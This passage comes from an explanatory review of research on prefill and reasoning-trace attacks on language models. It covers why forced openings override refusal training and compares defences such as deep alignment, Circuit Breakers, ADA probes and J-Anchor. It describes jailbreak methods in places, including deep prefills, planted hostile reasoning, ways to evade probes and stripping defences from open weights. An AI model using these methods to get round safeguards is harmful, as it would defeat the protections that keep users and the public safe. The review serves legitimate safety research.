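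Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 1% of requests after either opening, compared with the 100% that Andriushchenko and colleagues reported for several older Claude models. Andriushchenko and colleagues paired the prefill with a prompt designed to get past refusals, while Brůna and colleagues left the requests as they were, so Haiku 4.5 might do worse against the combined attack.

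## Why does a forced opening override refusal?

After a forced opening, the model still has the whole request in its context, so it has the information it needs to refuse. Researchers have proposed several compatible reasons why it often doesn't. Refusal training may barely affect the later words of an answer, or the model may detect the harm without this leading to a refusal. It may also just be continuing the text, as any language model does.

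### Refusal training mostly changes the first few words

Shallow alignment is the name that Qi and colleagues give to safety training that mainly affects the start of an answer. To measure it, they compared a base model with the safety-trained version of the same model. They gave both versions 330 harmful requests and a harmful answer to each, written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position k in the answer, they calculated how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed:

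D(k) = Σᵥ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) log [π_aligned(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) / π_base(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎)]

Here x is the request, y₍<ₖ₎ is the answer before position k, and the sum covers every possible next token v. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the safety-trained and base models give identical probabilities. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. As the researchers forced more of each harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

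Ordinary training gives a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers rarely begin to help with something harmful and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that the training signal is also inherently weaker at later positions. They found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 early in the answer to 0.5 later.

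If shallow training is the cause, the attack should fail when the safety-trained model differs more from the base model later in the answer. Bach and colleagues tested this. At every step, they penalised the tokens that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained one did, and the success rate of four-token prefills fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. But this drastic change raised the divergence to 6–10 throughout the answer, and the penalised tokens were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. A more natural test comes from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), where a training method that suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20–100 also made models more resistant to prefills, though it may have changed other things too.

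### Recognising harm is separate from refusing

A model's activations can indicate that a request is harmful even when the model answers it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified one direction for harm and another for refusal. A direction is a pattern in the activations that researchers can measure or add. They found the harm direction at the last token of the user's request and the refusal direction at the last template token before the answer.

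Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. To tell the two apart, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

A commenter on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that a model that was truly refusing would not answer the question at all. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making words such as "No" and "Sorry" more likely. The experiment still separates the harmfulness and refusal directions, but the refusal direction may not represent a decision to decline.

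In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same signals while models were writing their answers. They studied three jailbreaks that rely on the prompt alone. Each weakened the harm signal, the refusal signal or both before the answer began, but the harm signal was still present as the model wrote the harmful text. In two of the three attacks, a strong refusal signal also appeared during the answer, which the researchers interpret as coming too late to change the answer.

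### Restoring refusal after a forced opening

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tried to reverse a prefill attack by changing the model's activations. Most of the experiments used 100 harmful requests and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. The model refused all the requests when they were sent plainly, but only 3% when its reply was forced to start with three words of agreement.

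Kwon first checked whether the model had detected the harm. A classifier that read the activations at the last token of the request gave an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1 to harmful requests the model complied with, and 0.055 to harmless ones. The opening could not have changed these scores, because it comes after the request and the model computes a token's activations only from that token and earlier ones. The high scores rule out the explanation that the model complied because it had failed to detect the harm.

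Kwon then added the harm direction to the activations across a 22-token window of the answer, covering the opening and the next 18 tokens. This brought refusals back to 41%. Adding it only to the first half of the window, the opening and about seven more tokens, brought them to 42%. Adding it only to the second half gave 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the very start of the answer gave 9%.

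Restoring refusal depended on adding the harm direction to the forced opening. When Kwon added it only to tokens the model had written, refusals came back in at most 3% of cases. Refusal was also much harder to restore after a longer, more committal opening, with rates of 6–12%. The "first half" in the paper's title therefore refers to a short stretch that includes the attacker's words, not half of a full answer.

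Some of this recovery had nothing to do with harm. In a related test, the harm direction raised the refusal rate to 48%, while random directions of the same size averaged 14% and ranged from 0% to 60%. Kwon also replaced the activations at the start of the answer with average activations from harmful requests, and the model refused every time. But average activations from harmless requests worked just as well, so any large enough disruption seems to stop the opening from suppressing refusal.

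In a third intervention, Kwon used 260 requests to measure the average difference between the model's activations early in a refusal and early in an attacked answer, then added that difference during attacks on 100 other requests. Refusals rose to 74%, compared with 0% for a random change of the same size. However, activations recorded during a refusal presumably also encode the words of that refusal, so adding the difference may simply push the model to write those words, without reversing whatever the attack did.

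### Does the opening suppress safety?

Kwon tested how the opening keeps its influence by interfering with attention, the operation a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. When Kwon stopped tokens early in the answer from attending to the opening, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. They stayed at 1–3% in a control that removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt. The recovery was 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12–30). Cutting attention to the opening later in the answer had almost no effect.

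The early cut also reduced the share of answers with harmful content from 51% to 18%, so some answers became harmless without becoming refusals. The cut could not affect the first word the model wrote, because the model computes that word at the last token of the opening. The experiment therefore tests only how compliance continues after the first word.

These results could mean that the opening suppresses a safety mechanism, which recovers when the link is cut. Kwon tested this by repeating the experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no refusal training and so nothing to suppress. Cutting the link reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while it stayed at 64% in the control. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control.

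The base models depended on the opening in much the same way, which suggests that the attack works mainly through ordinary text continuation. Safety training affects what the model does once the opening has less influence. When the cut made the compliant text less likely, 24% of the lost probability went to refusal words in the safety-trained model, compared with 3% in the base model. Kwon's experiments don't establish whether this small effect is a suppressed mechanism recovering or a learned fallback.

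*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a harmful prompt stopped mid-sentence, models tended to finish the sentence before they refused, which also fits the continuation account. That tendency may be why Vega and colleagues had more success with unfinished sentences than with complete ones.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, describe a more active contest between continuing and refusing. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by placing a phrase that invites continuation just after the user's message, and studied the model's attention heads, the small units that carry out attention. On one set of requests, making three "safety heads" five times stronger reduced the attack's success rate from 16% to 4%. Strengthening three "continuation heads" by the same amount instead raised it to 64%.

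Kwon, by contrast, could switch off any single attention head in Qwen2.5-1.5B without affecting refusals of plain requests. The two findings are compatible, because a head can have a large influence when researchers amplify it even if other heads compensate when it is switched off. Deng and colleagues' fivefold boost is far from normal operation, so their figures are weak evidence of how much these heads matter in an ordinary attack.

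### The refusal signal fades along the opening

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked the refusal and harm signals through the forced opening and into the model's own text. It used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation in the middle of the model will make more likely later on. The refusal signal measures how strongly the activation promotes words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the harm signal does the same for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". A score of zero is the average for harmless requests, and each unit is one standard deviation among them.

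The table shows average scores at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B for 572 attacks that used the same opening.

| Signal and outcome | First token of opening | Last token of opening | Average while the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 383 successful attacks | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal, 189 failed attacks | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harm, 383 successful attacks | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harm, 189 failed attacks | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

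In successful attacks, the refusal signal fell by more than half along the opening, while the harm signal fell by about a sixth. Yang and colleagues call this refusal-state erosion. They say the refusal signal reaches its harmless level by the end of the opening, but at this layer it was still 0.72 at that point and came close to zero only once the model was writing.

These figures show a correlation, part of which is expected. When an attack fails, the model usually writes a refusal, so refusal words score higher while it does. The refusal signal was also higher in failed attacks from the first token of the opening, which suggests that some requests were harder to attack from the start.

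Yang and colleagues also provide causal evidence with a defence that restores the refusal signal. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the attack's success rate on one set of requests from 65% to 1%, whereas similar changes in random directions left it at 50%. Two Qwen models showed a similar contrast. But on Google's Gemma 4, changes in random directions worked almost perfectly, so the benefit there may have come from disruption alone.

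### Does the harm signal survive?

Kwon measured the harm signal at the end of the request, where the opening can't affect it, and reports that it is intact. But Yang and colleagues report that the signal weakens when measured across the answer, where each token's activations combine information from the request and the opening.

In successful attacks, Yang and colleagues also found a much higher harm score, 3.80, at the assistant marker just before the opening. The drop from 3.80 to 1.55 can't be attributed to fading alone, because they scaled scores at the marker and in the answer against different sets of harmless readings.

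Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that how well classifiers detect a harmful answer depends on which token's activations they use. With activations from the latest token the model had written, harmful and harmless answers became harder to tell apart as the answer went on. When the researchers inserted a new assistant marker at the same point and used its activations instead, classifiers were over 99.5% accurate. The information about harm was therefore still available to the model, even where the latest token barely showed it. Some of that information probably came from the harmful answer itself, which provides more evidence as it gets longer.

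Chua and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a fading refusal signal, since they found that the signal stayed strong during two kinds of successful attack. But they studied prompt-based jailbreaks, defined the signal by comparing refusals with harmful answers, and reported it at the token where it peaked. Yang and colleagues measured the signal using a list of words and averaged it over many tokens. Nobody has yet applied both measures to the same prefill attacks.

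### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Kwon suggests training two otherwise matched models, one to refuse only at the start of an answer and the other to refuse deep into it, then repeating the attention cut. If shallow training explains most of the vulnerability, the second model should refuse after a forced opening without any cut. If ordinary continuation sustains the harmful text, the cut should reduce harmful content in both models, and the second should switch to refusing more often than the first.

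Researchers could test whether the gap between recognising harm and refusing is the main problem by strengthening the link between the two signals and then trying prefills. Chua and colleagues trained models to strengthen this link, but designed the method to defend against prompt-based attacks. Their training also included written refusals, so a further experiment would need to separate the effect of the stronger link from that of ordinary refusal training.

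Measurements of the fading refusal signal need a control with a harmless opening. Kwon found that a related measure of harm, taken at the start of the answer, dropped from 2.80 without an opening to 0.22 with the agreeing one. An unrelated opening that promised a fun fact lowered it further, to −0.82. If harmless openings also lower the refusal signal, its decline may largely reflect the change in wording rather than a specific effect of the attack on safety.

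### How far do the results apply to larger models?

Most of the internal evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Kwon's main results held on a second small model, Phi-3-mini, but only partly on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. Qwen still refused 24% of requests after the forced opening. Cutting attention didn't increase its refusals, but it did eliminate harmful content, which appeared in 23% of answers in the control. On the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, the opening reduced refusals from 100% to 15%, but Kwon didn't repeat the attention experiment on that model.

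Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that much larger models show some of the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of requests when its reply was forced to begin with the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Inserting a new assistant marker restored refusals to over 95%, even after 500 tokens. The model could evidently still recognise the harm, but the researchers couldn't examine its activations because its weights aren't public.

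Reasoning may make a bigger difference than model size. Yang and colleagues turned reasoning off in the Qwen models they tested, and Kwon's models also answered without reasoning first. GPT-OSS-120B usually refused when Struppek and colleagues planted an opening in its reasoning, so a model's ordinary tendency to continue the text it is given can't be the whole explanation.

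## Which defences withstand a forced opening?

A defence against prefilling has to make a model stop after its answer has begun to comply. This gets harder as the attacker writes more of the answer. Some defences that work against an opening of a few words fail against a deep prefill, which is many sentences or hundreds of tokens long.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests at length. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, so they could cut them off at almost any point and have another model continue. They counted the continuation as a refusal if its first 50 tokens included a phrase such as "I cannot". After 500 forced tokens, Gemma-2-9B without a defence refused at most 1.3% of requests.

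A model that refused everything would pass this test, so researchers also measure how often a defended model refuses harmless requests. Most use XSTest, a set of harmless questions containing words that might trigger a safety system.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues proposed deep alignment, the most direct fix for shallow safety training. They fine-tune the model on examples in which a harmful answer begins and then switches to a refusal. Ordinary training rarely includes such examples.

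Deep alignment works well against short forced openings but less well against long ones. When Yang and colleagues forced a brief opening on a deeply aligned Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded on at most 1% of requests. With 500 forced tokens, it succeeded on 56–66%, compared with 4–18% for Qwen3.5-4B. Zhang and colleagues found that older Gemma and Llama models with deep alignment refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens.

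Estimates of how deep alignment affects responses to harmless requests vary widely. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it left Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate on XSTest almost unchanged, moving it from 14.0% to 12.8%. Coalson and Hong tested the same kind of training on five models. The share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama3-8B answered fell from 98% to 26%. Gemma2-9B still answered all of them, but the training did little to protect it from prompt-based jailbreaks.

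Some training still works after a long forced opening. Yang and colleagues also tested Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce nonsense when its internal states are those behind harmful text. After 500 forced tokens, the attack succeeded on at most 3.2% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B and 4.2% with Qwen3.5-4B. The method may hold up because it responds to harmful content wherever it appears in an answer. However, Qwen's refusals of harmless requests in a second test set, OKTest, rose from 11.7% to 29%.

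Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way whether or not someone has tampered with its context. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, from June 2026, applies it to prefills. For each harmful request, the researchers record the original model's next-token probabilities at the point where its answer would begin. Call this distribution p. They then add a forced opening of k tokens and collect the predictions of the model in training, q₁ to qₖ, along that opening. Training reduces the average divergence between them:

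L = (1/k) Σₜ KL(p, qₜ)

At every point in the attacker's text, the model learns to predict what it would have written where that text began. For a harmful request, this is usually the start of a refusal. A small extra loss term, computed on written refusals, helps stop the model from learning to comply whether or not the attacker's text is present.

The researchers tested this on 50 new pairs of requests and openings. Before training, forced openings raised compliance by 52 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 36 points in Gemma-3-27B. After training, they didn't raise it in either model. With only 50 pairs, though, a remaining success rate of a few per cent could easily go unnoticed. The training openings followed FAR.AI's 23 strategies, which are mostly about a sentence long, so the protection may not extend to deep prefills. Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell only from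 59.4% to 58.6%, but MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

The same researchers tried training the model to match its internal activations instead of its predictions. This failed because the tampered and untampered versions share only the request, which comes before the opening. The opening can't affect activations that come before it, so training has no difference to remove. One such method left the effect of forced openings almost unchanged on Llama, at 50 points, and more than doubled it on Gemma, to 80 points.

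Coalson and Hong's fail-closed alignment aims to give a model redundant ways to refuse. In each round of training, the researchers identify a direction in the activations that the model relies on to refuse. They remove it, along with those from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse without them. After up to ten rounds, the average success rate of prefill attacks had more than halved, but Llama3-8B remained highly vulnerable even to forced openings of 5–25 tokens.

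The training examples may explain the weak result on Llama3-8B. They pair harmful requests with complete refusals, so the model learns several ways to start refusing but gets no practice at stopping a harmful answer it has already started. Three of the five models still resisted prefills well. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may also need training on prefills.

The method slightly reduced the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama3-8B answered, from 98% to 92%. Gemma2-9B's share fell from 100% to 76%. The training data included 200 other XSTest questions, so the drops could be larger on requests less like the training data.

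### Asking the model again partway through

Any-Depth Alignment (ADA), Zhang and colleagues' defence, leaves the weights unchanged and relies on refusal being strongest at the start of a turn. In its generative version, the server pauses the answer at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation. It adds a new assistant marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the server returns it and stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original answer.

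In the probe version, the server adds the marker, runs the model once and reads its activations there, so the model doesn't need to write anything. A simple classifier trained on harmful and harmless conversations then uses those activations to determine whether to stop the answer.

After 500 forced tokens, the generative version refused 79–94% of requests on Gemma-2-9B, depending on the test set, while the probe stopped 99.7–100%. Across the open-weight models tested, the probe still stopped close to 100% at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. The generative version did worse on models with weaker safety training, including one from DeepSeek. The probe could still detect harm from that model's activations even when the model didn't refuse.

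Both versions reuse the attention cache, so the server doesn't have to process the whole conversation again. A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length. But the checks happen at intervals, so some harmful text can reach the user before a check stops the answer.

Zhang and colleagues didn't write their prefills to fool the probe. An attacker who knew about the probe might look for harmful text that it scores as harmless, so the near-perfect results may not hold against such an attacker.

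### Restoring the refusal signal

J-Anchor, the defence from Yang and colleagues, tries to stop the refusal signal from fading as the model reads a forced opening. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the operator finds directions in the activations that promote refusal words and a direction that promotes words about harm. The operator then measures their usual levels on 500 harmless requests.
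2. For each new request, the software reads these signals at the assistant marker, before the forced opening. If neither is clearly above its usual level, the software leaves the model alone.
3. Otherwise, it sets a target for each refusal direction. The target is the larger of that direction's reading and the harm reading, multiplied by two or three depending on the model.
4. As the model processes the opening, the software raises any refusal signal that is below its target. Once the model starts writing, the software steps in only if a signal falls below its original reading.

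The targets come from readings taken before the attacker's text, so a longer prefill can't lower them. The harm signal helps when a model detects harm but shows little sign of refusing. On Qwen3.5-4B, attacks with 500 forced tokens succeeded on 9–24% of requests without this signal and 0–1% with the full method.

The second step preserves the model's performance on ordinary requests. When the researchers removed it and corrected the activations on every request, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43%.

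The table shows Yang and colleagues' results for two models. For each model, the first two columns show attack success rates on the StrongREJECT requests, and the third shows the share of harmless XSTest questions refused.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, short opening | Llama-3.1-8B, 500 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refused | Qwen3.5-4B, short opening | Qwen3.5-4B, 500 tokens | Qwen3.5-4B, harmless refused |
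|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 90.4% | 7.6% | 77.3% | 91.7% | 6.0% |
| Deep alignment | 0.3% | 60.1% | 10.0% | 0.3% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.9% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| ADA, generative | 1.0% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.0% |
| ADA, probe | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| J-Anchor | 1.0% | 0.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 6.4% |

J-Anchor did well on both models but was weaker on a third, Qwen3-8B, where attacks with 500 forced tokens still succeeded on 11.5% of the same requests.

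In the table, ADA appears to refuse many harmless requests, but that result depends heavily on the judge. The table's refusal figures come from a classifier called WildGuard. When Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge instead, the probe's refusal rate on Qwen3.5-4B fell from 40.8% to 4.8%, while J-Anchor's barely changed, at 6.8%. With DeepSeek as the judge, the probe refused slightly fewer XSTest questions than J-Anchor on all four models tested. ADA cuts an answer short when a check detects harm, and the two judges may differ in whether they count an unfinished answer as a refusal.

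Yang and colleagues had to train the Qwen3.5 probe themselves because Zhang and colleagues hadn't released one for that model. Qwen3.5 solved 92% of a set of mathematics problems without a defence, 90% with J-Anchor, and 80% with the probe. Zhang and colleagues had found almost no false alarms on mathematics with the models they tested, so the drop in score with the probe may depend on the model and how well the probe was trained.

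### Judging only the request

The second step of J-Anchor is a monitor that reads activations from before the forced opening. Nothing the attacker adds afterwards can change these activations, so this kind of monitor gives the same result for a request regardless of the opening's length.

Plain harmful requests seem easy to detect this way. Kwon's classifier clearly separated harmful from harmless requests before the forced opening, and J-Anchor's monitor responded to all 100 plain harmful requests in a test on Qwen3.5-4B.

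But an attacker who can write a prefill can usually write the prompt too. Yang and colleagues tried prompts that three automated attacks had developed against the undefended model. The monitor responded to 89–99% of each attack's prompts, with the lowest rate for PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request. With J-Anchor running and no prefill, PAIR's prompts still got harmful answers to 21% of requests.

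A harder test used Crescendo, which builds up to a harmful request over several messages and adapts to the defended model's replies. The researchers then prefilled the first 500 tokens of the final answer. The monitor detected the attack in 84 of 100 conversations, and J-Anchor prevented a harmful answer in all but one of them. The other 13 failures came from the 16 conversations in which the monitor missed the attack.

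A monitor that reads only the request can miss evidence that appears only in the answer. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers struggled to tell harmful from harmless conversations immediately after the prompt, but did better at markers inserted later in the answer. A request-only monitor would also miss an attacker who asks for something harmless and introduces the harmful subject in the forced opening.

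J-Anchor's monitor can raise some false alarms without much harm because it doesn't block requests itself. With the correction left on for every request, Qwen3.5-4B's refusals on XSTest rose only from 6.4% to 8.8%. A monitor that blocked every request it flagged would need to be much more accurate.

### Filters outside the model

A provider can also run a separate classifier over the conversation. The classifier judges the answer instead of continuing it, so a forced opening doesn't lead it to comply. Zhang and colleagues gave two of these classifiers the harmful requests with 500 tokens of a harmful answer. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 caught 96–100% of them and Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 91–95%, depending on the test set.

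In this test, the filters had plenty of harmful text to check. If the forced opening were a short agreement, a filter would have to rely on the request and whatever the model had written so far.

Llama Guard and Granite Guardian were prone to false alarms on different kinds of harmless conversations. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 1.3% of XSTest conversations but 13.2% of those with MMLU exam questions, while Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 8.6% and 3.1%, respectively. A provider would therefore need to test a filter on the kinds of requests its own customers send.

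The provider also has to decide when to run the filter. If it checks only the finished answer but shows the text as the model writes it, the user may already have read the harmful part. Checking more often catches harm earlier but takes more time and memory, because the filter has to process the conversation separately. For a 10,000-token answer, Zhang and colleagues measured nearly half a second and 938 megabytes of extra memory per check.

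Repeated attempts can also defeat a filter that catches most harmful answers. However, the provider of a hosted service can log blocked attempts and act on them, while someone running the model privately can keep trying unnoticed.

### Why protection fades with depth

The models in Ma and colleagues' study write an assessment and a decision before each reply. The study's depth test forced a decision to refuse, then added part of a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B's protection faded as that part got longer. A comparison of next-token probabilities before and after training helps explain why. The difference extended across the assessment, peaked around the decision and gradually disappeared during the reply. Training had changed how the model reached its decision much more than how it continued, so an attacker who writes far enough past the decision reaches a part of the answer where training has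 little effect.

The test also favoured the defence because it forced a refusal, while a real attacker could write a decision to comply. Ma and colleagues found that changing the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. The defence also made the models more cautious with harmless requests. In the version trained with a simple rule instead of a judge, refusals on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

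Bach and colleagues attribute the weaker training signal late in an answer partly to late tokens affecting fewer predictions than early ones. Their training method targets these late positions, and it reduced attack success rates by 48–98% across tests on Llama and Qwen models.

Longer prefills would help an attacker even if training worked equally well at every position. In the toy example with a 20% break-off rate, forcing only the first word gave an 11% chance of a complete ten-sentence answer. If the attacker writes the first five sentences, the model has only five chances to stop, and the chance of a complete answer rises to 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the attacker writes the first eight, it rises to 64%.

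The attacker has to supply the sentences in a deep prefill and gains only what the model adds to them. Zhang and colleagues generated theirs with a model they had trained to be harmful, and Yang and colleagues used one with its refusals removed. A deep prefill is most useful when the attacker can produce a plausible start but needs a more capable model to finish it.

ADA avoids much of this decay by creating a new start of turn wherever it checks. The model then judges the existing text from a position where its safety training is strong. J-Anchor keeps using the readings from before the forced opening, however long the attacker's text becomes.

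### Which defences can an attacker remove?

Deep alignment, Circuit Breakers, consistency training and fail-closed alignment all change the model's weights, so the protection is included when someone downloads the model. ADA, J-Anchor and outside filters depend on the code that runs the model, so someone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge about ADA.

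Further training can weaken protection stored in the weights, so a developer adapting a model for ordinary work could remove most of the defence by accident. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a deeply aligned Gemma-2-9B on harmless instructions. After 50 training steps, its refusal rate with 100 forced tokens had fallen from 90% to 10%.

Further training weakened ADA's probe much less. It still caught more than 99% of attacks at the same depth after 1,000 training steps on harmless data, and about 90% after the researchers deliberately trained Gemma on harmful answers. The probe helps only if the operator keeps it running.

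Even a trained defence can be easy to remove. The consistency training experiments stored their changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the original model. If a developer published the adapter as a separate file, users could switch off the defence by not loading it. Merging the adapter into the main weights would prevent this, although users could still retrain the model.

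Developers who release open weights have to rely on training to defend against prefilling, because people can run the model on their own machines. Of the trained defences that Yang and colleagues tested with 500 forced tokens, only Circuit Breakers kept attack success below 5% on both models.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers has more defences to choose from, because customers can't change the code on its servers, even though they may be able to write the start of an answer. The company can combine a trained defence with monitors, filters and checks during generation. J-Anchor and the ADA probe require access to the model's activations, which the host has but a customer building on its API usually doesn't. That customer may still be able to use the generative version of ADA, which needs only a way to start a new assistant turn partway through the answer.

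## What happens when a reasoning trace is edited?

An attacker who edits a reasoning trace may be able to change the answer that follows. But the model can also recover, because it may continue reasoning after the edit and detect the problem. Models are good at recovering from isolated mistakes in their reasoning, but they recover much less reliably from text that an attacker wrote to change their behavior.

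### Mistakes and noise

The most extensive experiment on mistakes comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They collected traces from nine open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and logic problems that every model had solved without interference. They edited each trace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, deleted everything after the edit, and had the same model continue the trace eight times.

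The table lists the seven edits and how much each changed the length of the trace on the mathematics problems. Each figure is the median of the nine models' average changes.

| Edit | What it does | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's step | Adds a correct step that a different model wrote | +6% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords all the reasoning so far | −37% |
| Random characters | Makes the latest step unreadable | +18% |
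| Encyclopedia text | Replaces the latest step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +158% |
| Wrong step | Adds a faulty piece of reasoning | +16% |
| False fact | Inserts an invented mathematical statement | +20% |
| Unrelated reasoning | Replaces the latest step with the start of reasoning about another topic | +35% |

Von Recum and colleagues counted a model as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. By this measure, most models recovered from most edits nearly every time. Early edits did more damage than late ones, probably because the model had less correct work to build on.

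Larger models generally recovered better. In one comparison, with the edit 30% of the way through the trace, the smallest model recovered 65% of the time, an 8-billion-parameter model 94% and QwQ-32B 99%. The researchers also had models finish each other's edited traces. QwQ-32B recovered 97% of the time from the smallest model's traces, while the smallest model recovered only 67% of the time from QwQ-32B's. Recovery therefore depends mainly on which model continues the trace.

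Models often responded to an edit by expressing doubt. After a paragraph about the American Civil War appeared in its reasoning on a problem about two-digit numbers, one model wrote "Wait", said the passage was irrelevant and returned to the question. In ordinary reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after errors or noise, then fell back to normal within about five sentences. This share was slightly higher in traces that later reached the right answer.

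Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It kept the content of the reasoning but removed much of the hesitation, so only about 7% of the reworded sentences expressed doubt. The models then continued in the same style, expressing doubt in about 8% of sentences, and usually stopped sooner. On the mathematics problems, paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including those that introduced errors. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that a model that picks up a confident style checks its work less.

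That explanation is plausible, but paraphrasing also changed much more text than the other edits, which affected only one step. In science and logic, irrelevant text and random characters did more damage than paraphrasing.

The researchers tested the role of doubt more directly by adding the word "Wait" after each edit to the logic problems. This raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was unrelated reasoning near the start. For each of the other edits, the average gain was at most about 3 points. An expression of doubt seems to help most when the model's reasoning is unrelated to the problem.

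Recovery can also be expensive, since providers and customers pay for the extra text. Wikipedia paragraphs lengthened the traces by 229% on average, although much of that increase came from two models whose output became more than seven times as long. The other seven models' traces grew by 53–167%. An attacker could therefore use noise to run up costs or slow a service down, even if the answers stayed correct.

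### When the trace starts with someone else's reasoning

An earlier experiment by Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found much weaker recovery. They planted text at the start of the trace, before the model had done any reasoning of its own. The text was empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, or a flawed attempt at the right question. The main tests used five models from DeepSeek's R1-Distill series, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

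All four kinds of text reduced accuracy, by as much as 92% of its original level. The larger models almost always recognised unrelated reasoning when the researchers showed them the text and asked whether it addressed the question, but they often failed to act on the problem when the same text appeared in their own trace.

Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the researchers planted only the first 10% of an unrelated trace. The smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest. The researchers found similar trends in two other model families.

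The researchers read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model to see what was going wrong. In 28 of them, the model carried on with the unrelated problem. In 29, it stopped to reconsider at least once, but only checked details within its current line of reasoning.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text helped most when that text was a flawed attempt or full-length reasoning about an altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

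Several R1-Distill models appear in both studies, so a difference in models can't fully explain the gap. Von Recum and colleagues left at least the first tenth of the model's own reasoning largely in place and usually changed a single step. They also used only problems that all the models could solve. In the 2025 experiment, the planted text was the only reasoning the model had to build on. An attacker who can choose where to insert text would have good reason to write at the start.

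### Why recovering from mistakes isn't enough

When a trace contains a mathematical error, the model can check it against the question. A plan for carrying out a harmful request doesn't contradict the request, because it does what the user asked, so the model has to reject it on safety grounds rather than by finding a mistake.

Even a model that recovered from 99% of randomly chosen errors could fail against an attacker who tries many edits and keeps the one that works. The attacker can also write in a confident style, leaving out the hesitation that might prompt the model to reconsider.

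In a hostile version of their experiment, Yang, Lee and colleagues paired a harmless user question with a planted trace that switched to one of 200 harmful requests and included a short argument for answering it. The attack failed if the model refused or answered the harmless question instead. In each of three model families, the smallest model was the most resistant to the attack.

When the researchers put nearly the same text in the user's message, the pattern reversed for R1-Distill, with larger models resisting better than smaller ones. Testing these models with harmful prompts could therefore misrank their resistance to attacks on their reasoning. The smallest models did better against those attacks partly because they ignored the planted text and answered the original question, which doesn't necessarily mean they were better at recognising harm.

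### Planting hostile reasoning

Brůna and colleagues tested whether hostile reasoning works by itself or needs a forced opening to the visible answer. They used an older model without safety training to write a step-by-step plan for each of 100 harmful requests, then inserted it as reasoning, either alone or with their generic or specific opening. The table shows the share of requests each model fully complied with, with results for the openings alone for comparison.

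| Model | Plan only | Generic opening | Plan and generic opening | Specific opening | Plan and specific opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
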